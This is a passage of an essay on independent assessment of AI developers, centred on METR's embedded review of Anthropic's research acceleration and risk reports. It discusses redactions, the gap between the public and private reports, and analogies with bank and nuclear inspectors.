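Under either account, the dismissals could harm future assessments. Employees who have seen colleagues dismissed after talking to METR, and who don't know what those colleagues did wrong, have good reason to say little. Someone who would have mentioned three exceptions a month earlier might then tell an assessor only that the filters work well. Developers can reduce this fear with a written rule on what staff may tell assessors and through which channels. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. That instruction is useful,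 but staff also need to know what happens if they misjudge what to share.

### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed report so far by assessors with deep access. It examines how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of the increase is due to AI. It has no direct bearing on how many people could misuse a model, but an assessor of misuse could face the same problems with evidence.

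METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's data included scores for unreleased models, computing records and internal surveys. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that in a small number of cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

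METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The main published calculation uses an index of benchmark scores and estimates growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

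Readers can dispute that calculation, but METR's judgement also rested on material they can't see. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and in METR's words it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

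Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a longer defence by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

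The safety argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't check how much of the missing evidence it covers or infer which way that evidence points. Thezvi reads METR as implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. According to METR's own, more cautious summary, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

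METR's account of possible research bottlenecks is a reason to want deep access and to be careful with the results of that access. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR might therefore have reached a different answer after a brief visit. Even eleven weeks may not have been enough, and METR says it is not confident in its assessment.

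McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedded programme announced in October. It is unclear whether more of the evidence would have stayed in the public version under that programme's narrower redaction rights.

### What METR found by reading the private reports

METR also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports during 2026. In May, it reviewed the section on automated research in the February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR agreed but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence, but it agreed because of other information that had appeared since, including its own tests.

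The February report also relied on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published. METR's reviewers say in their *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that they did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. Readers of the May review can still follow most of METR's objections, because problems such as a small sample or a miscounted answer are easy to explain without revealing trade secrets.

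In November, METR reviewed the same section of the August report after reading both the public and private versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

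*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions differ. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

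The public sentence was defensible because the central estimate was below two, but it omitted how close the estimate was and how uncertain Anthropic was. The same could happen with a misuse estimate of 14.8 extra attacks a year and a limit of 15. "Below the limit" would be true, but nobody outside the company could see how little assurance it gave. Only a reviewer with both versions could have found the problem in the August report. This is the best argument for deep access in METR's work so far.

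METR's autumn 2026 publications also show that a developer's control over an assessor's text can vary widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions.

| Publication | What the developer could do | What METR could tell readers about redactions |
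|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | Veto it or redact any part | That there were none |
| Summary of the summer trial at OpenAI, 22 October | Redact sensitive information from a broad summary of a 61-page report | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| Assessment of research speed, 5 November | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence |

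Anthropic could also edit METR's summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. A right to edit is harder for readers to account for than a right to redact, because an edit doesn't leave the visible gap that a redaction can.

Redactions need not undermine a report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of their internal AI agents. METR was able to state that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

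### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. Charnock and colleagues also cite American rules that require nuclear plant operators to give resident inspectors office space and the same access as regular employees. The rules also forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its resident inspectors to another site after seven years at most, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

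There is better evidence on how leniency toward banks differs between regulators than on whether sharing an office with a bank makes examiners lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compares federal and state regulators that take turns examining the same American banks. Federal examiners downgraded the banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. The difference was related to how much weight each regulator gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to the regulator's resources.

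This is a good reason to rotate between organizations as well as individuals. If METR and a government institute took turns assessing the same developer, a consistent difference between their findings would reveal a bias that neither might notice in itself. But the study did not compare resident examiners with visiting ones, so it can't show how long an assessor can safely stay.

Rotating assessors is also harder in AI. Few people are qualified, and developers worry that an assessor who moves on will take their secrets to a rival. A new assessor would need weeks to learn the developer's systems, and a frequently updated product might change several times in those weeks.

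The clearest difference between METR and government inspectors is legal power. American bank examiners can question a bank's officers under oath, and the nuclear regulator can order a plant to shut down. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If the invitation ends, METR can complain publicly but can't demand to stay.

How much the public needs to see also depends on the assessor's legal power. Bank supervisors keep their examination ratings confidential, but they can order a bank to fix what they find. A voluntary assessor can't order a developer to do anything, so publication is its main way of getting the developer to act. If it had to keep its findings confidential, it would have little influence.

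### Deep access or open evidence

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's safeguards have a 10% chance of containing a serious fault. An outsider who publishes all the evidence would find such a fault 30% of the time, and an embedded assessor would find it 80% of the time. If the outsider reports no fault, the chance of one falls to 7.2%.

If a quarter of the embedded assessor's findings never reach readers, because of redactions or tactful wording, readers learn of 60% of faults. A reassuring report then lowers the estimated chance of a fault to 4.3%. The embedded assessor remains more informative until about five-eighths of the findings fail to reach readers. On these figures, deep access is worth having even with substantial redaction. The assessor's right to say when a redaction matters is even more valuable, because it stops readers from taking an incomplete report as reassurance.

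The calculation assumes that the assessor correctly judges what they see. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, questions that assumption for the risk of losing control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the science is too young for anyone to simply "verify" a company's safety claims. She wants assessors to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can form their own views instead of relying on the assessor's.

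She expects openness to have three benefits. Developers could learn from each other's safety practices, which they can't easily share in private. Scientists outside the companies, who gain less from fast progress, could contribute to safety standards. Readers could tell which assessors are competent and which are just friendly to the developer. She acknowledges that trade secrets and limited staff will prevent complete openness, and says METR did not publish its prompts or code from the Hugging Face investigation.

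Her case is strongest where experts disagree about what the evidence means, as they did over much of the material on research speed. Some facts about misuse safeguards need less interpretation. For example, most readers could accept a trusted assessor's word on whether a filter runs on contractors' accounts. Estimating how many people would take up fraud because of a model requires judgement, so the assessor should publish as much of the reasoning as possible.

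McCandlish's worry about giving others a roadmap also applies to some safeguard details more than others. Details of how to get past the filters would help criminals, so the assessor should withhold them. But a competitor that learned how well a filter works, or how Anthropic organizes its reviewers, might improve its own safeguards. An assessor can decide in advance which parts of each input to publish.

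| Input | What the assessor can publish | What should stay confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the safeguards | The number of testers, their hours and their success rate | The methods that worked |
| Coverage of the filters | The share of products and traffic covered | The location of any gap, until the developer closes it |
| Incident records | Counts of bans and attempts by type of misuse | Users' identities and conversations |
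| Unreleased models | The date by which the current estimate needs revising | Detailed scores, until release |
| Release plans | Conditional estimates for each configuration | The plan, until the developer announces it |

A second assessor, such as a government institute, could check the confidential column by reading the unredacted report and stating publicly whether it supports the conclusions, without publishing the evidence. Thezvi endorses a more forceful version, in which Congress would subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report. The developer could also agree to publish the redacted evidence after a fixed period, perhaps a year, once it has lost most of its commercial value. Readers would see it too late to influence the model's release, but they would learn how far to trust the same assessor's next report.
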